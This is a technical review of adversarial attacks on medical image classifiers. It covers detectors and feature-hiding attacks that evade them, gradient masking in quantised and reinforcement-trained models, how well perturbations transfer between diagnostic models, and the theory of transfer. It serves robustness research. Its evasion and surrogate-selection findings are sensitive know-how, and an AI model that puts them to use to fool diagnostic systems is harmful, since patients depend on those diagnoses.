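A detector is meant to flag adversarial images without changing the classifier. In 2019, Ma and colleagues tested several on the retinal, chest X-ray and skin classifiers that their attacks had defeated. One used the network's deep features (the values in a late layer) and had an AUC above 98% for every attack and image type. Another used kernel density (how closely an image's features resemble those of training images in the same class) and had an AUC above 99%. A deep-feature detector trained only on FGSM or PGD images also recognised the other attacks perfectly.

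Those attacks had no reason to keep the features normal. Yao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, explain why they produce such conspicuous ones. In a two-class model, the derivative of the attack's loss with respect to feature i of the last layer before the logits is

(1 − p)(wᵢ₀ − wᵢ₁)

where p is the probability of the wrong class the attack wants, and wᵢ₀ and wᵢ₁ are the weights from that feature to the logits of the original and wrong classes. The first factor is always positive and the second is constant. Every step therefore pushes the feature in the same direction, often beyond the values found in ordinary images.

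Yao and colleagues introduced the attack in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (2020), an earlier version of this work. It uses an extra term that keeps the features in every layer close to those of normal images. They later tested it more widely. Their attacker knew the classifier's weights but not which detector was in use. The table gives detection AUC for PGD at a budget of 1/256, without and with the extra term.

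| Detector | Retina | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 99.4% → 73.4% | 100% → 82.3% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (spacing of nearest neighbours) | 99.6% → 73.2% | 100% → 49.1% |
| Neural network trained on features | 100% → 58.6% | 100% → 33.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance from average features | 100% → 4.2% | 100% → 0% |

The attack still changed the diagnosis in 99.5% of retinal images and 90.9% of X-rays. With the threshold set to flag 10% of normal retinal images, the kernel density detector caught only 13.2% of the adversarial ones.

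The Mahalanobis detector's AUC of 0% means that it separates adversarial images from real ones perfectly, but in the wrong order. The adversarial images were closer to the average than the real ones, so a detector that also flagged images unusually close to the average would catch them. An attacker could presumably respond by aiming for a typical distance. A detector with an AUC near 50% is harder to repair because its scores for the two groups overlap.

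Yao and colleagues also tried attacks aimed at a single detector. On retinal images, an attack built against kernel density reduced that detector's AUC to 51.6%, but the neural network detector still scored 95.0%. Combining detectors may therefore stop an attacker who prepares for only one. Yao and colleagues trained their detectors on conventional attacks, so their results don't rule out a better detector. The results do show that Ma and colleagues' AUCs don't measure security against an attacker trying to avoid detection.

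Recent work has the same gap. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) describes a detector that adds random noise to an image and flags it if the model's output changes a lot. Across X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs, the detector caught 94.8% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of normal ones. The attacks were FGSM, its iterative version, PGD and DeepFool, none of which is designed to produce perturbations that survive added noise. DeepFool's images are particularly easy to detect this way because the attack stops just past the decision boundary. If one image in 10,000 were adversarial, the detector would also raise about 300 false alarms for each adversarial image.

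### A quantised model for malaria

Quantisation stores and processes a network's numbers at lower precision so that the network can run on small devices. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* (Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem, 2026) tests quantisation on Swin-Tiny, a transformer used to detect malaria parasites in images of blood cells. Converting its linear layers from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers cut the file to about a quarter of its size, and accuracy stayed at 98%.

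Under FGSM, the 8-bit model kept 68% accuracy and the original only 15%. But 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.03 reduced the 8-bit model's accuracy to 0%. Hasan and colleagues conclude that quantisation had masked the gradients and that PGD's repeated steps overcame this masking.

The PGD result is convincing evidence that the 8-bit model is not robust, but the explanation that rounding made the gradients zero is doubtful, because PGD would then have failed too. The published algorithm also computes the gradients for both attacks on the original 32-bit model and then tests the resulting images on both versions. In that case, rounding in the 8-bit model can't have affected the gradients, and the FGSM gap arose because perturbations failed to carry over from the 32-bit model to the 8-bit one.

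Even that would be surprising, because the two versions' internal features were almost identical (a cosine similarity of 0.987). A second transformer, ViT-Tiny, showed no gap under FGSM. Hasan and colleagues do not describe a gradient-free attack or an AutoAttack run, either of which would have helped settle the question. The study therefore measured a lack of robustness but did not establish masking.

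### Training by reinforcement learning

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained photograph classifiers with reinforcement learning, in which the network picks a class, partly at random, and receives a reward if it is right. The table compares a six-layer network trained this way with an ordinary one on CIFAR-10.

| Test | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
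|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| PGD, L2 budget of 7 | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD, L∞ budget of 8/255 | 13.4% | 15.8% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack, as part of AutoAttack | 11.6% | 12.0% |

The large advantage appears only under L2 PGD. During that attack, successive gradients of the reinforcement-learning network pointed in inconsistent directions, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2, compared with 0.8 for the ordinary network. Perturbations computed on the ordinary network reduced the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.3%, far lower than perturbations computed from its own gradients did. The budget check also suggests a failed attack, because accuracy fell only from 71.2% to 55.8% as the L2 budget grew from 0.5 to 7, even though a budget of 7 allows a root-mean-square change of 32 grey levels.

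This is masking, and Zou and colleagues largely agree. They write that reinforcement learning makes adversarial images harder to find but does not remove them.

Their L2 attack also seems to have been weak in general. An ordinary ResNet-18 kept 46.1% accuracy under it, which they attribute to the network's design. But if the test measured robustness, adversarial training should have raised that accuracy, and it lowered it to 28.5%.

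Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave a more credible gain. Accuracy at the Square Attack stage was 32.4%, compared with 19.6% for adversarial training alone. These are probably the accuracies after the whole suite, because AutoAttack normally runs each attack only on the images that survived the previous ones, and the published figures fit that pattern. The comparison model was fairly easy to beat, since its adversarial training used single-step perturbations of only 3/255. All the tests used everyday photographs, so the size of any gain for diagnostic models is unknown.

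## How well perturbations carry over to another diagnostic model

An attacker who lacks the target model's weights has to rely on a transfer attack, which uses perturbations made on another model. Published results vary widely. Some attacks completely reversed a retinal model's ranking of patients, while others lowered its AUC by only 0.01. Much of the variation comes from how much the two models have in common.

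### Three image types and a shuffled control

In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova and colleagues varied how closely the surrogate and the attacked model matched in architecture, starting weights and training images. Their simulated attacker could not query the attacked model, and so could not tell whether a perturbation was working.

The experiments used two standard convolutional networks, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, and three public datasets: 88,702 retinal photographs, 112,120 chest X-rays with 14 possible findings, and 327,680 small patches from lymph node sections. Some networks were trained from random weights and others from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, which is common practice in medical imaging. The training images for each task were split into two halves with no patients in common, so a surrogate could be trained on the same images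 as the attacked model or on different ones.

The main comparisons use FGSM and 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is 2.55/255. Random noise of that size might also lower AUC, so Bortsova and colleagues shuffled the values of each perturbation among the pixels, which keeps the size of the changes but destroys their alignment with the gradient. With the shuffled perturbations, AUC was 0.85 for retinal photographs (0.86 without any perturbation) and stayed at 0.75 for X-rays and 0.87 for lymph nodes. The unshuffled perturbations lowered AUC to between 0.50 and 0.56 on average for networks that started from random weights and were trained on the same images.

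At the larger budget of 0.06, shuffled FGSM perturbations alone reduced the retinal AUC to 0.73, so part of the damage at that size is ordinary image corruption. Shuffling also breaks up any smooth patterns in the perturbation. A perturbation computed for a different image would have kept those patterns and been a stricter control.

### Pre-training on photographs

The next table gives the attacked model's AUC when both models were trained on the same images. Each AUC under attack is an average across FGSM and PGD and both architectures.

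| Architectures | Surrogate starts from | Attacked model starts from | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack | | Random | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same | Random | Random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same | ImageNet | Random | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Same | Random | ImageNet | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
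| Different | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different | Random | Random | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | ImageNet | Random | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Different | Random | ImageNet | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

On retinal photographs, pre-training affected transfer more than architecture did. When the surrogate and target models had both started from ImageNet weights, the target's AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.00 if they shared an architecture and to 0.24 if they did not. When the perturbations came from a randomly initialised surrogate and the target was a pre-trained model with a different architecture, AUC fell only to 0.86. Someone who tested only this last combination would conclude that perturbations hardly transfer.

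The effect of shared pre-training was smaller on X-rays, where AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.31 when the surrogate had the same architecture and to 0.50 when it had a different one. Pre-trained X-ray models also lost more AUC to attacks from randomly initialised surrogates of another architecture (0.19) than randomly initialised models did (0.11). Pre-training may therefore have made these models easier to attack, whatever weights the surrogate started from.

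The pattern was reversed for lymph node images. Between models with the same architecture, AUC fell to 0.41 when they were randomly initialised but only to 0.61 when they were pre-trained. The gap was much smaller between models with different architectures, at 0.71 against 0.75.

Bortsova and colleagues noticed that attacks transferred best between pre-trained models on the tasks where pre-training had improved ordinary performance the most. AUC improved by 0.08 for retinal photographs and 0.03 for X-rays, and did not improve for lymph nodes. Three tasks are too few to establish this relationship. The experiment also had only one surrogate and one attacked model of each kind per architecture, so it can't show how much the figures would change with retraining.

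The pre-training result helps interpret earlier work by Finlayson and colleagues, who reported in 2018 that PGD attacks transferred almost perfectly between independently trained models.

| Task | AUC after transfer | Accuracy after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.002 | 0.01% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.014 | 15.1% |
| Melanoma | 0.071 | 37.9% |

Their surrogates had the same architecture, ImageNet starting weights and training data as the attacked models. Bortsova and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.00 on retinal photographs under the same condition. The choice of measure makes a large difference in the melanoma row, where the model still classified more than a third of the images correctly but ranked almost all melanomas below almost all benign moles.

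### Different training images

Perturbations usually transferred less well when the surrogate was trained on different patients from the attacked model. The next table covers only randomly initialised models. "Other half" means the surrogate was trained on as many images as the attacked model but from different patients, and "quarter" means it was trained on about half of those images.

| Architectures | Surrogate's training images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
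|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same | Same half | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same | Other half | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same | Quarter | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different | Same half | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | Other half | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different | Quarter | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

When the surrogate and target models shared an architecture, training the surrogate on different patients raised the AUC under attack on all three tasks, by 0.08 to 0.26. When the architectures differed, the change of patients had a substantial effect only on retinal photographs. Both halves of the data came from the same collection, so training a surrogate on images from another hospital with other equipment would probably have a larger effect.

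Bortsova and colleagues write that the effect of different data held for both architectures and both attacks, but their supplement shows no such effect for DenseNet-121 on retinal photographs. Its AUC under FGSM was 0.45 whether the images were shared or different, and its AUC under PGD was 0.53 with shared images and 0.51 with different ones. The whole change in the retinal average came from Inception-v3, whose AUC with different images rose from 0.29 to 0.54 under FGSM and from 0.51 to 0.74 under PGD.

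Halving the surrogate's training set weakened transfer substantially on retinal photographs and slightly on X-rays. On lymph nodes it seemed to help the attack slightly, but that result is doubtful. In the supplement, all four results for Inception-v3 surrogates are the same to two decimal places with the larger and smaller training sets, which suggests that somebody copied the figures or tested the same network twice.

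A further experiment simulated a developer with a small private collection. The attacked models learned from about a tenth of the first half of the data (roughly 3,900 retinal photographs, 4,000 X-rays or 14,900 lymph node patches), while the surrogates learned from the whole second half. The attack hardly affected randomly initialised models, and the retinal AUC fell only from 0.61 to 0.60. But an AUC of 0.61 is barely better than chance, so the retinal model's stability has little practical value.

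The pre-trained retinal models were much better on unaltered images, with an AUC of 0.88. Attacks made with a pre-trained surrogate reduced this to 0.13 when the surrogate had the same architecture as the attacked model and 0.45 when it had a different one, even though the surrogate was not trained on any of the attacked model's training images. Keeping training data private therefore gave a retinal model little protection if it started from public weights. AUC fell by at most 0.11 for pre-trained X-ray models and at most 0.06 for lymph node models.

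The lymph node result also weakens the case for the proposed link between transfer and the benefit of pre-training. With the small training sets, pre-training lowered AUC on unperturbed images from 0.81 to 0.79, yet perturbations transferred slightly better between pre-trained models than between randomly initialised ones.

Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers consider avoiding standard architectures, public data and pre-training, provided performance doesn't suffer much. Retinal models would suffer without pre-training, since starting from random weights lowered AUC on unattacked images from 0.94 to 0.86 with the large training set and from 0.88 to 0.61 with the small one. This loss would affect every patient, while the benefit would appear only if somebody attacked the model.

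Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that transfer attacks on visual models outside medicine also often rely on the attacked model's training data and number of classes. Success rates obtained this way may not apply to an attacker who has neither.

### One step or many

PGD is the stronger attack when the attacker has the model's weights, but not always when the perturbations are transferred to another model. On retinal photographs, FGSM lowered the average AUC of randomly initialised models to 0.44, while PGD lowered it only to 0.56. FGSM was more effective for all four pairings of surrogate and attacked architecture. The two attacks were almost equally effective on X-rays (0.55 and 0.57) and lymph nodes (0.56 for both).

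The supplement shows that FGSM's advantage on retinal images disappears when perturbations are transferred between pre-trained models. With different architectures, PGD lowered AUC to 0.28 and 0.16 in the two directions, compared with 0.32 and 0.20 for FGSM. The gap was wider for the pre-trained models with small training sets, where average AUC was about 0.23 under PGD and about 0.35 under FGSM. These results do not support a general claim that single-step attacks transfer better, so an evaluator has to try both FGSM and PGD.

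The clearest case of poor transfer comes from three-dimensional segmentation. Malik and colleagues trained all six of their main architectures from scratch, so none shared pre-trained weights. On the smaller abdominal CT collection, PGD perturbations computed on a UNet with a budget of 8/255 lowered that network's Dice score by 43.7 points. The same perturbations lowered the other five networks' scores by 1.3 points on average, little more than the 0.7-point drop from random noise. FGSM did less damage to the UNet (26.2 points) but more to the other networks (3.4 points). The frequency attack transferred much better, lowering the other networks' scores by 43.4 points on average.

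### Success rates without a baseline

Later studies of pre-trained classifiers report some high transfer rates, but several lack the controls needed to interpret them. For their 2025 *LatAtk* paper, Li and colleagues fine-tuned four ImageNet-pre-trained networks on skin and retinal images. In multi-class tasks, PGD's success rate when transferred to a different network was 16% to 33% for skin images and 54% to 94% for retinal images.

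Their success-rate formula requires that the surrogate classified the original image correctly, but it doesn't require this of the attacked model. On skin images, perturbations generated with ResNet-50 had a success rate of 15.6% against VGG16, which already misclassified 12.9% of unaltered images. Ordinary mistakes could therefore account for most of those successes. They can't account for the retinal results, because the networks misclassified only 13% to 18% of unaltered retinal photographs.

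The retinal rates fit the strong transfer that Bortsova and colleagues found between pre-trained models, but the size of the perturbations is uncertain because Li and colleagues give the limit as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another. They also describe no test with random noise. One set of skin results is suspicious too. The iterative attack VMI-FGSM has a success rate of exactly 57.81% against ResNet-50 whether the perturbations came from VGG16, DenseNet or Inception-v3, and three different networks would be very unlikely to produce the same rate.

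Akhtom, Singh and Chew's *Unveiling Hidden Variables in Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2024) illustrates why a noise control matters. They computed perturbations on a ResNet-50 that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays, then tested them on an EfficientNet-B0. Under PGD with ε = 0.05, the ResNet-50 was still 84.7% accurate, but the EfficientNet-B0's accuracy fell to 50.9%. They attribute the difference to architecture and conclude that EfficientNet-B0 is more vulnerable.

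At that budget, the EfficientNet-B0 labelled every X-ray as COVID-19. The ResNet-50 also shifted towards COVID-19 under its own FGSM attack. At ε = 0.1 it classified all 2,631 COVID-19 images correctly, more than at ε = 0.01, but it also labelled nearly all the healthy images as COVID-19. An attack that raises the loss should push COVID-19 images towards "normal". These perturbations seem to have disturbed both networks as strong noise might, so the study provides little evidence about transfer.

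### The study with 3,500 configurations

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, combined seven models, seven attacks, five budgets and four sets of medical images into 3,500 configurations. Four of the models were convolutional networks and three were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate each patch to the others. The study tested transfer only within each family, so it provides no evidence about whether perturbations carry over from a convolutional network to a transformer or the reverse.

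Averaged over attacks and data sets, the success rates at the different budgets fell within narrow ranges.

| Family | White-box | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 93.1%–94.1% | 75.5%–79.0% |
| Vision transformers | 99.5%–100.0% | 91.4%–92.8% |

Curl and colleagues used the models with their ImageNet weights and did not fine-tune them on the medical tasks. They also counted every image that a model got wrong after perturbation as a success, including those it would have got wrong anyway. Their figures therefore do not refute the claim that perturbations transfer poorly.

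A network that hasn't learned to classify skin lesions will misclassify most of them even without an attack. Random guessing would be wrong 86% of the time on the seven skin classes, 89% on the nine tissue classes and 80% on the five retinal classes. The transformers misclassified 100% of the chest X-rays in both white-box and transfer tests, which is easier to explain if the models can't do the task than if the attacks transferred perfectly.

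The small effect of the perturbation budget supports this reading. Raising the budget sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255, increased the convolutional networks' transfer rate by no more than 3.5 percentage points, although at 76% it had ample room to rise. Curl and colleagues conclude that attack success is largely independent of perturbation size. In experiments by Bortsova and colleagues on retinal photographs, however, increasing the budget from 1.3/255 to 5.1/255 lowered the average AUC under transferred PGD from 0.72 to 0.37. Existing errors do not depend on the budget, so they would produce the nearly constant rate that Curl and colleagues observed.

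The gap between white-box and transfer rates is more informative than the rates themselves, because errors present before the attack affect both equally. For convolutional networks, the gap was at least 14 percentage points, so perturbations lost some of their effect on another network. The study also reports a 92.3% transfer rate for an attack that combines the gradients of all the models in a family. As described, that combination includes the attacked model, so it was not a true transfer attack.

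### When transfer is poor and when it is not

There is good evidence that plain FGSM and PGD perturbations transfer poorly between models that differ in their initial random weights, architecture and training patients. When the surrogate model in this test had the smaller training set, AUC fell by 0.06 on retinal photographs and X-rays, but by 0.16 on lymph node images, a drop that could matter in practice.

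Poor transfer is also a fair objection to Ma and colleagues' claim, based on white-box tests, that medical models are unusually easy to attack. Bortsova and colleagues point out that when the attacker lacked the target model's weights, perturbations became visible before they became highly effective. On X-rays, perturbations with a budget of 2.55/255 were already visible and left randomly initialised models with an average AUC of about 0.56.

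Perturbations can transfer from one diagnostic model to another. Retinal models pre-trained on ImageNet failed under perturbations made with other pre-trained models, including models with a different architecture or different training patients. Such pre-training is common, and Finlayson and colleagues noted in 2018 that nearly all of the most successful published medical image models were fine-tuned versions of a few ImageNet networks. Perturbations may also transfer between diagnostic tools that share a large pathology model. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (2026) describes an attack on such models that is designed to transfer.

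A failed transfer attack is weak evidence that a model is robust unless the surrogate plausibly resembled that model. A minimum test of a fine-tuned retinal classifier uses a surrogate that started from the same public weights, because a randomly initialised one could miss almost all of the transfer.

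## Why a perturbation made for one model often fails on another

A transfer attack computes its perturbation from the surrogate's gradient, but the attacked model's own gradient determines how much damage the perturbation does. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked this out with the same linear approximation that underlies FGSM. If g is the attacked model's input gradient and δ is the surrogate's perturbation, the attacked model's loss rises by approximately

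Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

The surrogate's loss does not appear in this sum, so a perturbation that defeats the surrogate completely may do nothing to the attacked model.

### How well the two gradients agree

Suppose the gradient of the attacked model's loss with respect to three pixels is (3, −1, 2). The table gives the predicted rise in that loss for three signed steps of size ε.

| Source of the signs | Signs | Predicted rise |
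|---|---|---|
| The attacked model itself | (+, −, +) | 3ε + 1ε + 2ε = 6ε |
| One surrogate | (+, +, +) | 3ε − 1ε + 2ε = 4ε |
| Another surrogate | (−, −, +) | −3ε + 1ε + 2ε = 0 |

Each surrogate has two of the three signs right, but the second has the wrong sign for the pixel that matters most.

Under an L2 budget, the predicted rise is ε‖g‖₂ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. The cosine, which Demontis and colleagues call the gradient alignment, is 1 for a white-box step, so it gives the share of the white-box gain that transfers. For two unrelated gradients over 150,528 values, its magnitude is typically about 0.003. A cosine of 0.1 would be far above chance, but the perturbation would still need to be ten times as long as a white-box one to produce the same predicted rise. This may be why Bortsova and colleagues found that perturbations became visible before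 they transferred well.

The formula also contains the length of the attacked model's gradient, so a model with a steep loss is easier to attack from any surrogate.

Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten 8s and 9s, with separate sets of 5,900 images for the surrogate and the attacked model. Their models ranged from linear classifiers to small neural networks. Transferred attacks came closer to the error rate caused by a white-box attack when the surrogate's gradient aligned better with the attacked model's. They found the same pattern in software that detects malicious Android apps.

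Larger networks fit the theory less well. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared five ImageNet classifiers and found that their gradients were almost perpendicular to each other. Yet on 100 photographs that all five had classified correctly, perturbations made on one network cut the others' accuracy to between 5% and 39%, while random noise reduced it much less.

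These perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 23 grey levels, although less than 2 was enough to fool the network used to make them. Their large size could partly compensate for a weak alignment. But the linear approximation usually fails within a single grey level, so the gradient at the original photograph is of little use for predicting what happens 23 levels away.

### Bounds based on similarity and smoothness

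Yang and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, proved lower and upper bounds on the probability that a perturbation transfers between two models. They count a perturbation as transferred only if both models classify the original image correctly and both misclassify the perturbed one. For a targeted attack, both must give the wrong answer the attacker chose. The table shows how the main quantities affect the two bounds.

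| Quantity | Meaning | Effect of an increase |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity, S | Cosine between the two models' gradients: the lowest over all images and labels for the lower bound, the highest for the upper bound | Raises both bounds |
| Roughness, β | The most that either model's gradient can change per unit of distance | Lowers the lower bound and raises the upper bound |
| Gradient size, B | A limit on the length of either model's gradient | Raises the upper bound |
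| White-box success | Share of images on which the attack fools the surrogate | Raises the lower bound |
| Ordinary error rates | Share of unaltered images that each model gets wrong | Lowers the lower bound |

A model with a small β is smooth, meaning its gradient barely changes along the perturbation. For two smooth models, the similarity between their gradients at the original image therefore largely determines whether the attack transfers. They must share many adversarial images if their gradients are aligned, and can share only a few if their gradients are perpendicular. Rough models can share many even with perpendicular gradients, because two jagged decision boundaries can run very close together while their gradients point in different directions almost everywhere.

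Yang and colleagues used this result to train groups of networks that vote on each image. On handwritten digits, a group trained only to have perpendicular gradients was 0% accurate under PGD at a budget of 0.1, while a group also trained for smoothness was 93.0% accurate. This agrees with the theory but doesn't isolate the effect of transfer, because smoothness also protects each network against white-box attacks.

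In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) adapted the lower bound to study the choice of surrogate. They measured smoothness by the largest curvature of the loss at real images, instead of the fastest gradient change anywhere in the space of possible images. Their bound also rises with gradient similarity and the smoothness of the surrogate.

The bounds are useful for the direction of each effect, but they are too loose to predict a transfer rate for real networks. Take the most favourable case for the lower bound, with a perfect white-box attack and no errors on unaltered images. With the small constants that Yang and colleagues expect, the guaranteed transfer rate is then at most about

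1 − √(2 − 2S)

The bound is 55% for a similarity of 0.9 and zero for 0.5. It uses the lowest similarity over all images, so one image with dissimilar gradients can remove the guarantee. The bound is negative for the nearly perpendicular gradients that Liu and colleagues measured, although many of their perturbations transferred.

The upper bound on targeted transfer is

(average loss of surrogate + average loss of attacked model) / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

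where ℓ is the lowest loss for the attacker's chosen class, over both models and all images, before the attack. Suppose each average loss is 0.1, ℓ is 2, εB is 0.9 and β is zero. At most 43% of perturbations can transfer if the gradients are perpendicular, while the limit is 100% if they are identical. If βε² is 0.3, the limit for perpendicular gradients is 122%, which says nothing.

A value of 2 for ℓ is also optimistic, because in a two-class task it means that neither model gives any image more than a 14% probability of the wrong class. A single borderline image lowers ℓ to 0.69, and the bound no longer applies in this example.

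The problem is more basic for ReLU networks, because their gradients jump and so no finite smoothness constant β exists. Zhang and colleagues avoid infinite values by measuring curvature only at the original image, but the curvature can be higher further along the perturbation.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

An attack can overfit the surrogate model it was computed on, much as a model can overfit its training data. The first gradient step tends to exploit broad weaknesses that other models may share, but later PGD steps increasingly follow the curvature of the surrogate's loss, which may differ in other models.

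Suppose a perturbation has two components, a and b, with a² + b² no larger than 1. The first component exploits a weakness of both models, and the second affects only the surrogate:

surrogate's loss = 2a + 3b²

attacked model's loss = 2a

At the original image, the gradient with respect to b is zero, so a single L2 step puts the whole budget into a. PGD usually starts with b slightly above or below zero. It soon reaches the budget limit and then moves along it, reducing a and pushing b further from zero.

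| a | b | Surrogate's loss | Attacked model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.87 | 0.50 | 2.48 | 1.73 |
| 0.50 | 0.87 | 3.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.94 | 3.33 | 0.67 |

PGD ends where the surrogate's loss is highest, but the attacked model's loss there is only a third of its loss after the single step. In less extreme cases, the attacked model's loss stops rising while the surrogate's keeps increasing.

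Demontis and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of variance. They trained each surrogate on ten different samples of the same data and measured how much its loss at a given image varied. If the loss varies a lot, its local maxima move whenever the training sample changes, and an attack that ends at one of them may fail even against a retrained copy of the surrogate. Attacks made on surrogates with a more variable loss did transfer less well. For every type of model, the strongly regularised, and so simpler, version was the better surrogate. Many of these simple surrogates worked almost as well when trained on a fifth of the data.

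In Liu and colleagues' results, perturbations of equal size transferred slightly less well when made in 100 steps than in one. A single L2 step reduced the surrogates' average accuracy to 3%, and 100 steps of an optimiser reduced it to 0%. On the other networks, average accuracy was 17.6% after the single step and 20.4% after the 100 steps. This pattern would be expected if the longer attack overfitted to its surrogate, but most of the 2.8-point difference came from one surrogate, GoogLeNet, and the test used only 100 photographs.

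Overfitting may also explain why FGSM transferred better than PGD between retinal models with different random starting weights, but not between pre-trained ones. Models that start from the same weights probably share more of their curvature, so PGD's later steps would remain useful. FGSM's advantage may also come from its perturbation often having a larger L2 norm at the same ε, because it moves almost every pixel by the full budget, whereas PGD can move some pixels by less.

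### Stopping just past the surrogate's boundary

Minimum-perturbation attacks can fail on another model because they stop as soon as the surrogate's prediction changes, and the attacked model's decision boundary may be slightly further from the original image.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured this gap for networks trained on handwritten digits. The surrogate's boundary was on average 1.64 from the original image along the direction of a one-step L2 attack. A second network's boundary was 0.32 away from the first, or 0.63 if the second network was adversarially trained. When the attacked model's boundary is the more distant one, the perturbation needs to be roughly 20% longer for the ordinary network and 38% longer for the adversarially trained one, whereas DeepFool lengthens its final perturbation by only 2%.

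These are averages over digits, and some photographs need much larger changes. Liu and colleagues scaled up a one-step L2 perturbation made on one network, VGG-16, until it also fooled another, ResNet-152. Fooling ResNet-152 on all 100 photographs took root-mean-square changes of up to 81 grey levels.

Sometimes the surrogate's nearest decision boundary has no counterpart in the attacked model. For one photograph of a fish, Liu and colleagues plotted the surrounding region that each network classified correctly. Only VGG-16's region contained a small hole where the answer was wrong. The closest adversarial image for VGG-16 lies in that hole, but a slightly larger perturbation in the same direction could return the image to the correct class.

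A fixed-budget attack such as PGD avoids stopping just past the surrogate's decision boundary by using its whole budget to raise the loss, and the Carlini–Wagner attack can avoid this with a positive κ. Both can still overfit to the surrogate, because moving further past its boundary helps only if the attacked model has a boundary in the same direction.

### Why perturbations transfer at all

In high dimensions, two unrelated models should have almost perpendicular gradients, so successful transfers need explaining. The earliest of the main explanations, from Goodfellow and colleagues, is that different networks learn roughly the same linear classifier. ImageNet models have nearly perpendicular gradients, which is strong evidence against this explanation, at least for large networks. Barati and colleagues attribute adversarial images to the way a model converges during training, but concede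 that their theory cannot explain transfer between architectures.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that models share non-robust features, which help with classification but can be reversed by a small perturbation. Models trained on similar data would learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses them in one model would also affect another.

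Their main experiment tested whether perturbations contain real information about the classes.

1. Take each training image and choose a wrong class for it.
2. Perturb the image until an ordinary network predicts that class.
3. Label the perturbed image with the wrong class, so that a picture of a dog might have the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

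On CIFAR-10, the new network was 63.3% accurate when the wrong labels were chosen at random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. It was still 43.7% accurate when each original class always received the same wrong label. The second result is more convincing because everything a person can see in the images pointed to the wrong answer, so the network must have learned from the perturbations.

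To connect this to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images that they had perturbed and relabelled using a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's perturbations most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images. This supports the theory, but five architectures is a small sample, and they might differ in other ways that affect both results.

Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that every adversarial image works this way. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that do not transfer and from which a network cannot learn to classify ordinary images. Non-robust features that do help classification may also be less strange than they sound. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that they are entangled with robust features and uses this finding to make targeted perturbations that transfer.

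Tramèr and colleagues compared the decision boundaries of a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network by moving away from each digit in three directions: towards an adversarial image, towards a digit of another class, and at random. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the digit. The main exception was the support vector machine in the adversarial direction.

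They also counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations worked on the same digit. With two fully connected networks, about 25 of the 44 perturbations that fooled the surrogate also fooled the other network. With two convolutional networks, which are closer to diagnostic models, only about 2 of 15 did.

Tramèr and colleagues showed that perturbations do not always transfer, even between models that are both accurate and vulnerable to attack. They trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of perturbations transferred. Then they altered two central pixels in every image so that the product of their values revealed the digit. Only the quadratic classifier could use this clue. Both classifiers were still easy to attack, but neither model's perturbations worked on the other.

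The boundary and feature accounts are compatible, since the first describes what has to coincide for an attack to transfer and the second suggests why it would. The two-pixel experiment fits both, because adversarial images stopped transferring between the classifiers when the classifiers learned different features. The variance account of Demontis and colleagues mainly concerns failure, explaining why attacks built on some surrogates miss weaknesses in the attacked model.

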